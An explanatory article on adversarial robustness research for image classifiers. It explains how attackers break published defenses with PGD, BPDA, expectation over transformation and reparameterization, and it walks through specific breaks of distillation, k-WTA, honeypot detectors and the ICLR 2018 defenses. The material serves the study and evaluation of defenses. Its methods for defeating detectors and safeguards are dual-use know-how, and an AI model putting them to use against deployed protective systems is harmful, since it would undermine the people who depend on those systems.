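# Attack and Defense in Adversarial Robustness Research: What a Culture of Breaking Published Work Achieved and Cost

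## Adversarial examples and what counts as a defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the typical example of a photograph that a state-of-the-art image classifier labels a tabby cat with 88% confidence. The same classifier labels a second version guacamole with 99% confidence, though the two pictures look essentially the same to a person. By Carlini's count, researchers wrote over nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years. Many of these papers propose a defense, which is a way of building or training a model to stay accurate on such inputs. A few researchers, including Carlini, specialize in showing that defenses published by others do not work.

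The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) extended the attack to nonlinear classifiers and got malicious PDF files past malware detectors. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found the same weakness in deep networks that classify images, and coined the name "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the attack to a single fast calculation.

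### The threat model

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that each belong to one of ten classes, such as cat, truck or airplane. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels and is stored as 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The customary rule lets an attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, which researchers write as 8/255, about 3% of the full range. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). A budget limits the size of the change under a stated measure of distance, which here is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number.

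The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In the CIFAR-10 case, the attacker wants any wrong label, may change the picture within the 8/255 budget, and has full knowledge of the model, its weights and the workings of the defense. An attack with this full knowledge is called a white-box attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written by both builders and breakers of defenses, bases this assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883, a rule from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. The guide allows the defender a small secret, like a cipher's key, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction qualify.

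A threat model constrains both the defender and the attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. If researchers claim robustness only to changes below a certain size under one measure of distance, a successful attack under another measure may be useful to know about but does not count against the claim. Researchers use "break" to mean a demonstration that a published defense is much less robust than its authors claimed, under their own threat model.

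There are good reasons to doubt that 8/255 on tiny photographs corresponds to any real danger. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the budget is unrealistically large, because simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images altered by a standard set of attacks, and that results on low-resolution pictures do not carry over to bigger ones. Detection is hardly a solution, though, since the same experiments found other attacks that succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails under such a simple rule will almost certainly fail under a realistic one. Even if the rule was unrealistic, it helped research by letting laboratories that disagreed about a defense agree on what would settle the matter.

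### Robust accuracy, and how to search for the worst case

The figure that authors claim for a defense is usually its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker works on each of them within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the fraction of inputs on which the model predicts the correct class for all permitted changes. For a classifier *f* and *N* test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, that is

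$$
\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}.
$$

This definition requires answers to be correct as well as stable. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is immune to manipulation, but its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%. An ordinary undefended network does worse. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists one that classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255.

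The "for every" condition is hard to check because an image has too many permitted versions to try them all. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph can take up to 17 values within the budget, so the photograph can have as many as 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a count with almost 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer.

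Random noise is a poor test of how a classifier handles deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gap with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. With 3,072 inputs and an ε of 8/255, the shift is about 96*m*. If the directions are random instead, most of the small shifts cancel, and for weights of similar size the total is typically less than 2*m*. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not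 linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

So the attacker needs to know which way to push each number, and the gradient supplies that. A network in training has a loss, a number that is high when its answer is wrong, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss fastest. The most widely used attack, projected gradient descent, follows that direction step by step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's standard tool:

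$$
x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)
$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after *t* steps, *y* its true label, θ the network's weights, *L* the loss and α the size of a step. At each step, the attack determines whether raising or lowering each number in the picture increases the loss, and moves the number by α in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then returns any number outside the allowed region to the edge of that region. For example, if a red value is 120, the budget might confine it to the range from 112 to 128. The attack might start it at random on 123 and, with steps of 2, move it to 125, 127 and 129, after which the projection returns it to 128. All 3,072 numbers move at once. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single such step of size ε, and the 2013 attack on PDF detectors already used the same loop of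 descending and projecting.

### One success refutes, many failures do not prove

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no possible attack works, so a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness.

Suppose a paper reports a robust accuracy of 60% for its defense, and an outsider then produces altered versions of 9,000 of the 10,000 test pictures, each within 8/255 of its original and each misclassified by the model. The true robust accuracy is then at most 10%, however many other attacks failed in the paper's own tests. A skeptic doesn't have to trust the outsider, and can check the result by subtracting each original from its altered version, confirming that no pixel value differs by more than 8, and running the model on the altered pictures.

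An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it can miss adversarial examples that exist. If twenty attacks all fail to bring accuracy below 60%, the defense may be as good as claimed, or the attacks may have missed many adversarial examples because, say, their steps were the wrong size or too few. Results from Mądry and colleagues show the bound falling as the attack improves. They trained a network on adversarial examples generated during training, a method called adversarial training, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The same network scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty steps. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction. Certified defenses provide such proofs, but according to Croce and colleagues, the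 proofs often understate robustness by a wide margin.

Failed attacks are some evidence that a model is robust. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the runs all ended at similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that they could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. The conjecture has held up well on their own network. RobustBench, which uses a more varied set of attacks, lists their CIFAR-10 model at 44.04% accuracy under attack, less than two points below their own figure.

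Attacks that work on existing models may fail against a new defense even when the defense removes no adversarial examples. Some defenses, for instance, leave the attacker with missing, random or useless gradients (obfuscated gradients), so the search fails although the model still gives wrong answers to the same inputs. Researchers therefore distinguish static attacks, which they reuse unchanged, from adaptive attacks, which they design for a particular defense. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and regard an evaluation that relies on them alone as fundamentally flawed. By that standard, a defense needs a stated threat model, a robustness score that others could show to be wrong, and a determined attempt to do so by people who know how the defense works.

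### A cheap test

In most of computer security, such an attempt is laborious. No gradient leads from a compiled program to its bugs, so people have to find them one by one. Image classifiers are easier to attack, which Carlini says in his talk surprised him as a security researcher: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack can use the same software to compute the gradient with respect to the picture, then change the picture to raise the loss. Carlini says he can tell in two days whether a new defense for image classifiers works.

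The two-day figure comes from perhaps the most practiced attacker in the field, and it needs some qualification. The method needs gradients to flow through the model, and some defenses include steps that block them, such as rounding the input, which the attacker must first work around. Carlini and colleagues mention that the researchers who re-examined a group of defenses from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them, which is one reason they urge authors in the guide to release their code and trained models. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, also insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defense calls for its own analysis. The test takes little equipment or computing time, but it requires a skilled person who is willing to work on someone else's defense.

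### The breaking norm and novelty bias

The breaking norm is the shared expectation that others will attack a published defense and that a successful attack earns credit. In one example, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, and circumvented all of them, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks of their own. Before submitting their results, they contacted the team behind each defense and offered code or adversarial examples so that the team could check the attack. One team did not reply; the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then released their code publicly.

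Trying to break published work would be unusual in most of machine learning, where conferences and careers tend to reward new methods over checks of existing ones. This tendency is called novelty bias, and it favors new defenses because they are new methods. The researchers who develop a defense are best placed to test it, and Carlini and colleagues ask them, once it is finished, to switch to trying as hard as they can to show that it fails. But if they succeed, they no longer have a defense to publish, whereas an outsider who breaks it a few months later has a paper. This raises the question of what effect a norm that rewards refutation had in a field that mostly rewards new methods.

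## How a published defense is broken

Many published defenses scored well only because they obfuscated the gradients that attacks follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this problem in seven of the nine defenses they examined from one conference, and developed ways to recover a usable gradient.

Researchers already used the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave the attacker without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" when the defense's design makes this unavoidable, intentionally or not. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next because the defense is randomized. Exploding or vanishing gradients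 become enormous or shrink to almost nothing because a very long computation multiplies many factors together.

### Getting past a step with no gradient

Suppose a defender puts a preprocessor *g* in front of a trained classifier *f*, so that the model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)) for a picture *x*. The preprocessor might compress or smooth the picture to try to erase the attacker's changes. It can't alter ordinary pictures much, or the classifier would stop recognizing them, so *g*(*x*) stays close to *x*.

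An attacker can exploit that closeness. A network computes its answer in a forward pass, from the input to the label, and its gradient in a backward pass, from the loss to the input. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, keeps the real defense on the forward pass. On the backward pass only, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. When *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

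$$
\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}
$$

The attacker runs the picture through the preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change the original picture.

A model with a single input number shows the effect. Let the preprocessor *g* round the input to the nearest tenth, and let the score be 10(*g*(*x*) − 0.55), which is positive when the model chooses the right class. The input is 0.62 and the budget is 0.15, so the attacker may pick any value from 0.47 to 0.77. The preprocessor rounds 0.62 to 0.6, which gives a score of 0.5. Moving the input to 0.619 or 0.621 doesn't change the score, since both round to 0.6. The true gradient is therefore zero, so the search stays at 0.62 and the model looks robust.

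If the attacker treats *g* as the identity on the backward pass, the gradient is 10. To lower the score, the attacker moves the input down as far as the budget allows, to 0.47. The real preprocessor rounds this to 0.5, the score becomes 10(0.5 − 0.55) = −0.5, and the model gets the answer wrong. The adversarial example is genuine even though the gradient was an approximation, because it fools the model with the rounding in place.

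BPDA can also use a replacement other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. At a budget of about 8/255, a model with this encoding alone had kept 50% accuracy under the attack that Buckman and colleagues designed for it, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0%. When Athalye and colleagues also used the approximation on the forward pass, instead of the real encoding, the attack became many times less effective, and a similar attack on another defense did not work at all.

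The same problem can arise in models that nobody meant to defend. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns of it in heavily quantized networks, where developers round the internal numbers to make the network smaller. Standard gradient attacks may fail on such a network even if it is no safer.

### Random defenses and very long ones

Xie and colleagues proposed a defense that resizes each picture by a random amount and pads it with a border of random width before classifying it. A gradient that the attacker computes for one random choice may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages over the choices. If *t* is a random transformation drawn from a distribution *T*, the attacker follows the gradient of the expected output, which equals the expected gradient, and estimates it from *n* samples:

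$$
\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))
$$

Xie and colleagues had tried an attack on a small fixed set of random choices, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new random choices at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times they tested it.

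When a defense randomizes its inputs, the attacker has to average gradients at each step of the attack rather than average the results of separate attacks. Pang and colleagues tested a defense that blends each input with random other pictures. They ran many separate attacks and averaged the altered pictures. Tramèr and colleagues object that an average of failed attacks is unlikely to be a good attack. They put the blending inside the attack, so that each step used a gradient averaged over many blends. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same model's 42.5% without blending.

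Very long computations need a different approach. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. Given an input, it searches for the generated picture most like it, and classifies that picture instead. The search takes many steps, and a gradient that has to pass back through all of them is likely to vanish or explode. Reparameterization avoids the search. The attacker writes the picture as *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is a differentiable function whose outputs the preprocessor leaves unchanged:

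$$
g(h(z)) = h(z)\ \text{ for all } z, \quad\text{so}\quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))
$$

The attacker can then search over *z*, and *g* drops out of the calculation.

Using reparameterization with Defense-GAN's generator as *h*, Athalye and colleagues always found an adversarial example, though the changes were about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier required. But these examples would fool only an ideal Defense-GAN that always found the closest generated picture. The real one searches imperfectly and found slightly different pictures, which it classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, a cruder method, which succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also worked on PixelDefend, another defense with a long cleaning process, and reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

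Defenders have since turned to diffusion models, which clean a picture by removing noise in many steps. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the robustness literature, Kassis and colleagues found that the usual software computed incorrect gradients through those steps, and released a tool that computes them correctly.

### Signs of a faulty test

An author has no reason to use any of these methods without first suspecting the gradients. Athalye and colleagues list four results that should raise the suspicion:

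- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An attacker who takes many small steps can correct course after each one, and so should do at least as well as an attacker who takes one large step. If the single step works better, the longer search has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A black-box attacker can't see the model's weights or gradients. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. If it seems to, the gradients are misleading the search.
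- Unbounded attacks succeed less than 100% of the time. Without a budget, the attacker can replace the cat with a truck. An adversarial example therefore always exists, and a search that fails to find one is faulty.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A search with useful gradients should easily beat guesswork. In the rounding example, the gradient search finds nothing, although more than a quarter of the allowed inputs (those from 0.47 to 0.55) give the wrong answer.

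These signs sometimes appear in the original paper. Buckman and colleagues reported that thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model, a black-box attack that should have been weaker. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the defense's accuracy to 30%.

Verma and Swami, who combined several networks using an error-correcting code, reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half of its full range. Accuracy under the strongest such attack can't be that high, because an attacker allowed changes that large can turn every picture into the same uniform gray. The model can give that gray picture only one label, which is right about 10% of the time if there are ten equally common classes. Verma and Swami had presented the curve as evidence against gradient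 masking, since accuracy fell as the allowed change grew. Tramèr and colleagues took it as evidence of gradient masking, because accuracy didn't fall to zero.

Every masking defense that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of the four signs. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, and an author who uses a weak attack to test for a sign may miss it.

### k-Winners-Take-All

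Carlini's claim that anyone who can train a model can attack it assumes that both tasks have usable gradients. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to build a network that people could train but not attack. In an ordinary network, each layer passes on its positive numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. In a k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) network, each layer passes on only its *k* largest numbers:

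$$
\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

For example, when *k* is 2, a layer with the four numbers 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 passes on only 0.90 and 0.50. If a tiny change to the picture raises 0.49 to 0.51, the layer passes on 0.90 and 0.51 instead, and the 0.50 drops to zero. The next layer then receives its input from a different set of neurons. Across a whole network, such switches make the output jump, and the gradient is undefined at each jump.

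Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer, even a small change to the input will very probably cause a switch. They argued that training still works because a small change to the weights causes few switches, and these have a negligible effect on a loss summed over many pictures. Their stated aim was to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to eliminate them. In answer to Athalye and colleagues, they said that BPDA needs a smooth replacement, that they knew of none for k-WTA, and that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

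Xiao and colleagues reported that, on CIFAR-10, a k-WTA network with ordinary training kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, while a conventional network dropped to 0%. With adversarial training, the k-WTA network scored 50.7% and the conventional one 43.6%. They also checked whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones, which would have been a warning sign, and found that they did worse.

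The black-box attacks used to evaluate the k-WTA defense were all transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy. An attack that queried the k-WTA network itself would have been a better check.

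Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, where the original tests had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's scores as they moved a picture a tiny distance in a random direction. The scores stayed roughly constant, jumped, and levelled off again, all within a change of 0.1%. A gradient describes the slope of one of these plateaus, but not the jump at its edge.

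The attackers therefore needed the trend over a wider area. At each step, they estimated the average gradient around the current picture from 20,000 random perturbations, using noise about as large as the budget, and moved the picture accordingly. After 100 steps, the network with ordinary training had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 0.16%. The attack is simple, but it evaluates the network about two million times for each picture. This kind of averaging has since become routine enough to appear in a software tutorial. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, written for the robustness-testing library SecML-Torch, uses k-WTA as its example.

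The 0.16% is the more surprising result, because adversarial training alone gives a conventional network substantial robustness, and adding k-WTA removed almost all of it. If k-WTA defeats the attack used to generate the training examples, the model learns only from weak examples and has no protection against strong ones.

### Simplicity, and a loss that tracks success

Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques throughout, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. When a simple attack fails, it is easier to work out why. Hu and colleagues built a detector that accepts an input if random noise doesn't change the model's answer and a standard attack could change it in a few steps. They tested the detector with a loss made of four terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a picture that the model got wrong with high confidence, then moved it back toward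 the original until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

The attack should also cover the whole defense. Bafna and colleagues compressed each picture before classifying it, but tested the method on adversarial examples made without the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the attack, they could fool the model by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

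In a complicated defense, one or two parts may matter far more than the rest. The networks in Verma and Swami's ensemble apply an exponential function and then a logarithm. These steps nearly cancel out mathematically, but computing them makes the gradient unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed them, changed the loss, and restarted the attack several times for each wrong class. Accuracy fell from 57% to under 5%.

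Some attacks in the original papers had stopped too early. Pang and colleagues reported that another ensemble had 48.4% accuracy under ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a second type of attack reduced it to 0%.

Attacking a detector may require a different objective. Roth and colleagues' detector adds noise to an input and flags it if its class scores change in an unusual way. It catches standard attacks because they produce pictures that are either abnormally sensitive to noise or classified with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the rate was 17% against this attack and 0% when the attackers also averaged over the noise.

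The choice of loss caused a subtler problem for Yin and colleagues, who seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right. Their defense has one detector for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. In their own attack on it, they maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the cat detector gives a picture of a cat 5 points and the truck detector gives it 3. A change that adds 4 points to both counts as progress under this loss because the truck score rises to 7, but the cat score rises to 9, so the defense still chooses cat.

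Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the search finds the highest possible value. They replaced Yin and colleagues' loss with the score of one wrong class minus the highest score among the other classes, and tried each wrong class in turn. Robust accuracy dropped from 55% to 37%.

They don't treat any of this as a fixed rule. They used a loss they knew was inconsistent against EMPIR, a defense that takes a majority vote of three networks, and still reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. They also warn against copying their attacks, because for any given attack someone can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust.

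### A break on screen

In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2020) published a keystroke-by-keystroke recording of one of his breaks, with a voiceover. His target was a detector that Shan and colleagues were about to present at a leading security conference. Their method plants weaknesses, called honeypots, in a network during training, so that an attacker's search will tend to find them. Adversarial examples that exploit a honeypot produce a recognizable pattern of activity in the network, and the detector rejects inputs that show this pattern.

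The recording tracks the detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary picture. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks.

| Time into the recording | Stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Setup finished; Carlini starts on a standard attack | |
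| 44 minutes | The standard attack matches the published results | |
| 72 minutes | First break, with a tuned loss | 0.40 |
| 116 minutes | A redesigned attack | 0.25 |
| 142 minutes | Final attack | 0.017 |

Carlini (2020) describes both attacks in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. The first used a weighted sum of two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector. It worked with a weight of 8 on the detector, but 5 was too small and 10 was too large. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why they failed. His redesigned attack needs no weight. Each step targets the classifier while the label is still correct, and the detector once the label is wrong. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*,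 later named the weakness of the weighted sum "perturbation waste", meaning that the search can use up its budget satisfying one condition by a wide margin while still failing the other.

In response, Shan and colleagues added randomness and more layers to the defense, and Carlini did not test the new version. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the honeypot defense the following year, including its randomization. With the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, their attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 2% for attacks in the original tests. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded the detector.

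The recorded break took two and a half hours, counted from when Carlini first opened the code. Conditions were favorable, because Shan and colleagues had shared the code and a trained model with him. Still, he says that the time was not unusual and that the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues took about as long. In his view, breaking a defense is often a mechanical process that takes little deep thought. That seems to conflict with his claim with Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The recording suggests that both can be true, because Carlini used only standard or nearly standard techniques but still had to see that the loss was at fault and decide how to change it.

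### What a break refutes

A break usually exposes a weak evaluation, and sometimes an ordinary programming error. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) reports a bug in the evaluation code of a defense accepted at a leading security conference. Changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The figures in the defense's paper already contained evidence that the evaluation was wrong. Such a bug does not show whether the idea behind a defense is sound, but in this case the corrected test showed that the defense did not work.

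Tramèr and colleagues say they don't consider the methods they broke to be without merit. One of these, ME-Net by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels from a picture, reconstructs the picture and then classifies it. An attack that averaged over the random deletions reduced the accuracy of one version from 35% to 15%, so the published figure was far too high. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the classifier on its own, without the deletion and reconstruction. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, which surprised them, since the accuracy of a network without adversarial training usually drops to zero. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, much as Yang and colleagues had expected.

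The case for k-WTA is weaker. Xiao and colleagues claimed only that it makes adversarial examples hard to find, so an attack that finds nearly all of them refutes the idea as well as their evaluation. Thermometer encoding also did harm when combined with adversarial training. The combination scored 30%, well below the roughly 50% for adversarial training alone.

Carlini argues that a published defense should at least require a new kind of attack, because a sophisticated break can help researchers understand adversarial examples. If ordinary gradient descent breaks the defense, he thinks they learn little except that one particular idea does not work. He is less interested in whether the idea might be saved, but ME-Net suggests that part of an idea may survive a break, so even concluding that the idea does not work can go too far.

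Defenders still have to show that a revised defense works. Athalye and colleagues warn that changing a defense to stop a known attack does not make it robust, and that defenders must test the new version against an attacker who knows about the change.

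## The record of re-evaluated defenses

Attackers have refuted the robustness claims of more than forty published defenses, most of them in a handful of papers that each covered about ten. These papers differ in how the attackers chose their targets and in what they counted as a break. "All broken" can mean that the defenses have no accuracy left under attack, or that they keep some accuracy but no more than a simpler model would.

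### Defensive distillation

The first prominent case was defensive distillation, which trains a network and then retrains it on the class probabilities it produced. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the gain to distillation shrinking the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. A few years later, researchers would have read that number as a warning that the attack had failed because it lacked a usable gradient.

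In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also stopped the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke it with what the paper called a slight modification to a standard attack. Distillation had inflated the numbers that enter the network's last step, and Carlini and Wagner scaled those numbers back down. They could then make the network give a wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Within weeks they had three new attacks, published in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), that succeeded every time on networks with or without distillation.

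*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up that shares authors with the original paper, acknowledges that the method "can now be evaded" and proposes a variant. Carlini and Wagner needed only small changes to an existing attack to break distillation in 2016, which doesn't fit well with the suggestion in "now" that the defense worked until attacks improved.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such schemes from seven papers of the previous year. They counted a detector as broken only if it did no better than guessing, which meant catching half of the adversarial examples while wrongly rejecting half of the ordinary pictures. This was a demanding standard for their attacks,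 because they note that a detector would probably need a false alarm rate well under 1% to be usable in practice.

All ten schemes failed against an attacker who knew the detector. Six were much less effective than their authors believed even against an attacker who did not know a detector existed and used a strong attack on the classifier.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much more a picture had to be changed to fool a network protected by each of ten detection schemes than to fool an unprotected one, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. Five of the schemes forced no increase on either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. The largest increase on CIFAR-10 was 95%, but the altered pictures still looked the same as the originals because the changes needed to fool an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier are so small.

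### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete survey. They examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed robustness only to black-box attacks. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team circumvented six of those completely and one partially.

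The table lists the six defenses whose claimed accuracy can be compared with a measured one. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Defense | Pictures | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
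| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The perturbation budget is about 8/255 in most rows and about 4/255 for cascade adversarial training. The tests of input transformations used a different measure of distance.

Of the other three, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, dropped to 0% accuracy. Defense-GAN was only partly broken and kept 55% accuracy. The last, a method by Ma and colleagues for characterizing adversarial examples, dropped to 5%. Ma and colleagues told the attackers, Athalye and colleagues, that they had never intended it as a defense, but the attackers included it because the paper argued that the method was hard to evade. Without it, the result is six out of eight.

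The two defenses that kept their claimed accuracy were both forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training did so mainly because its authors had tested it with a strong attack and so claimed only low accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training gives over 70% accuracy at the same small perturbation budget.

### Thirteen defenses, and nine more

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, requiring each to illustrate an idea that the others did not. They finalized the list before they knew the results, and they reported all of them.

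The thirteen breaks fall into three groups. In the largest, eight defenses lost nearly all their accuracy. For instance, a network that Pang and colleagues trained with a new loss function kept 24% accuracy under a standard attack and less than 0.5% under a better one. Li and colleagues built a classifier that labels an image partly by how well the classifier can reconstruct it, and attacks on the CIFAR-10 version succeeded every time. The version for handwritten digits relied so heavily on random numbers that it misread even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could get a wrong answer by submitting the same image repeatedly.

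Three more defenses added little or no robustness to the models they protected. Two were the blending and compression methods already described. The third, by Yang and colleagues, was the only one of the thirteen that did not involve images. It tried to detect altered recordings by checking whether a speech recognizer transcribed the first part of a recording the same way alone as within the whole. The attackers had to raise the median size of their changes from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536, to evade it.

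The remaining two, ME-Net and Yin and colleagues' detectors, kept some robustness, but less than adversarial training alone provides. ME-Net combined with adversarial training fell from 50% in the original tests to 32% on re-evaluation, whereas the same kind of network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

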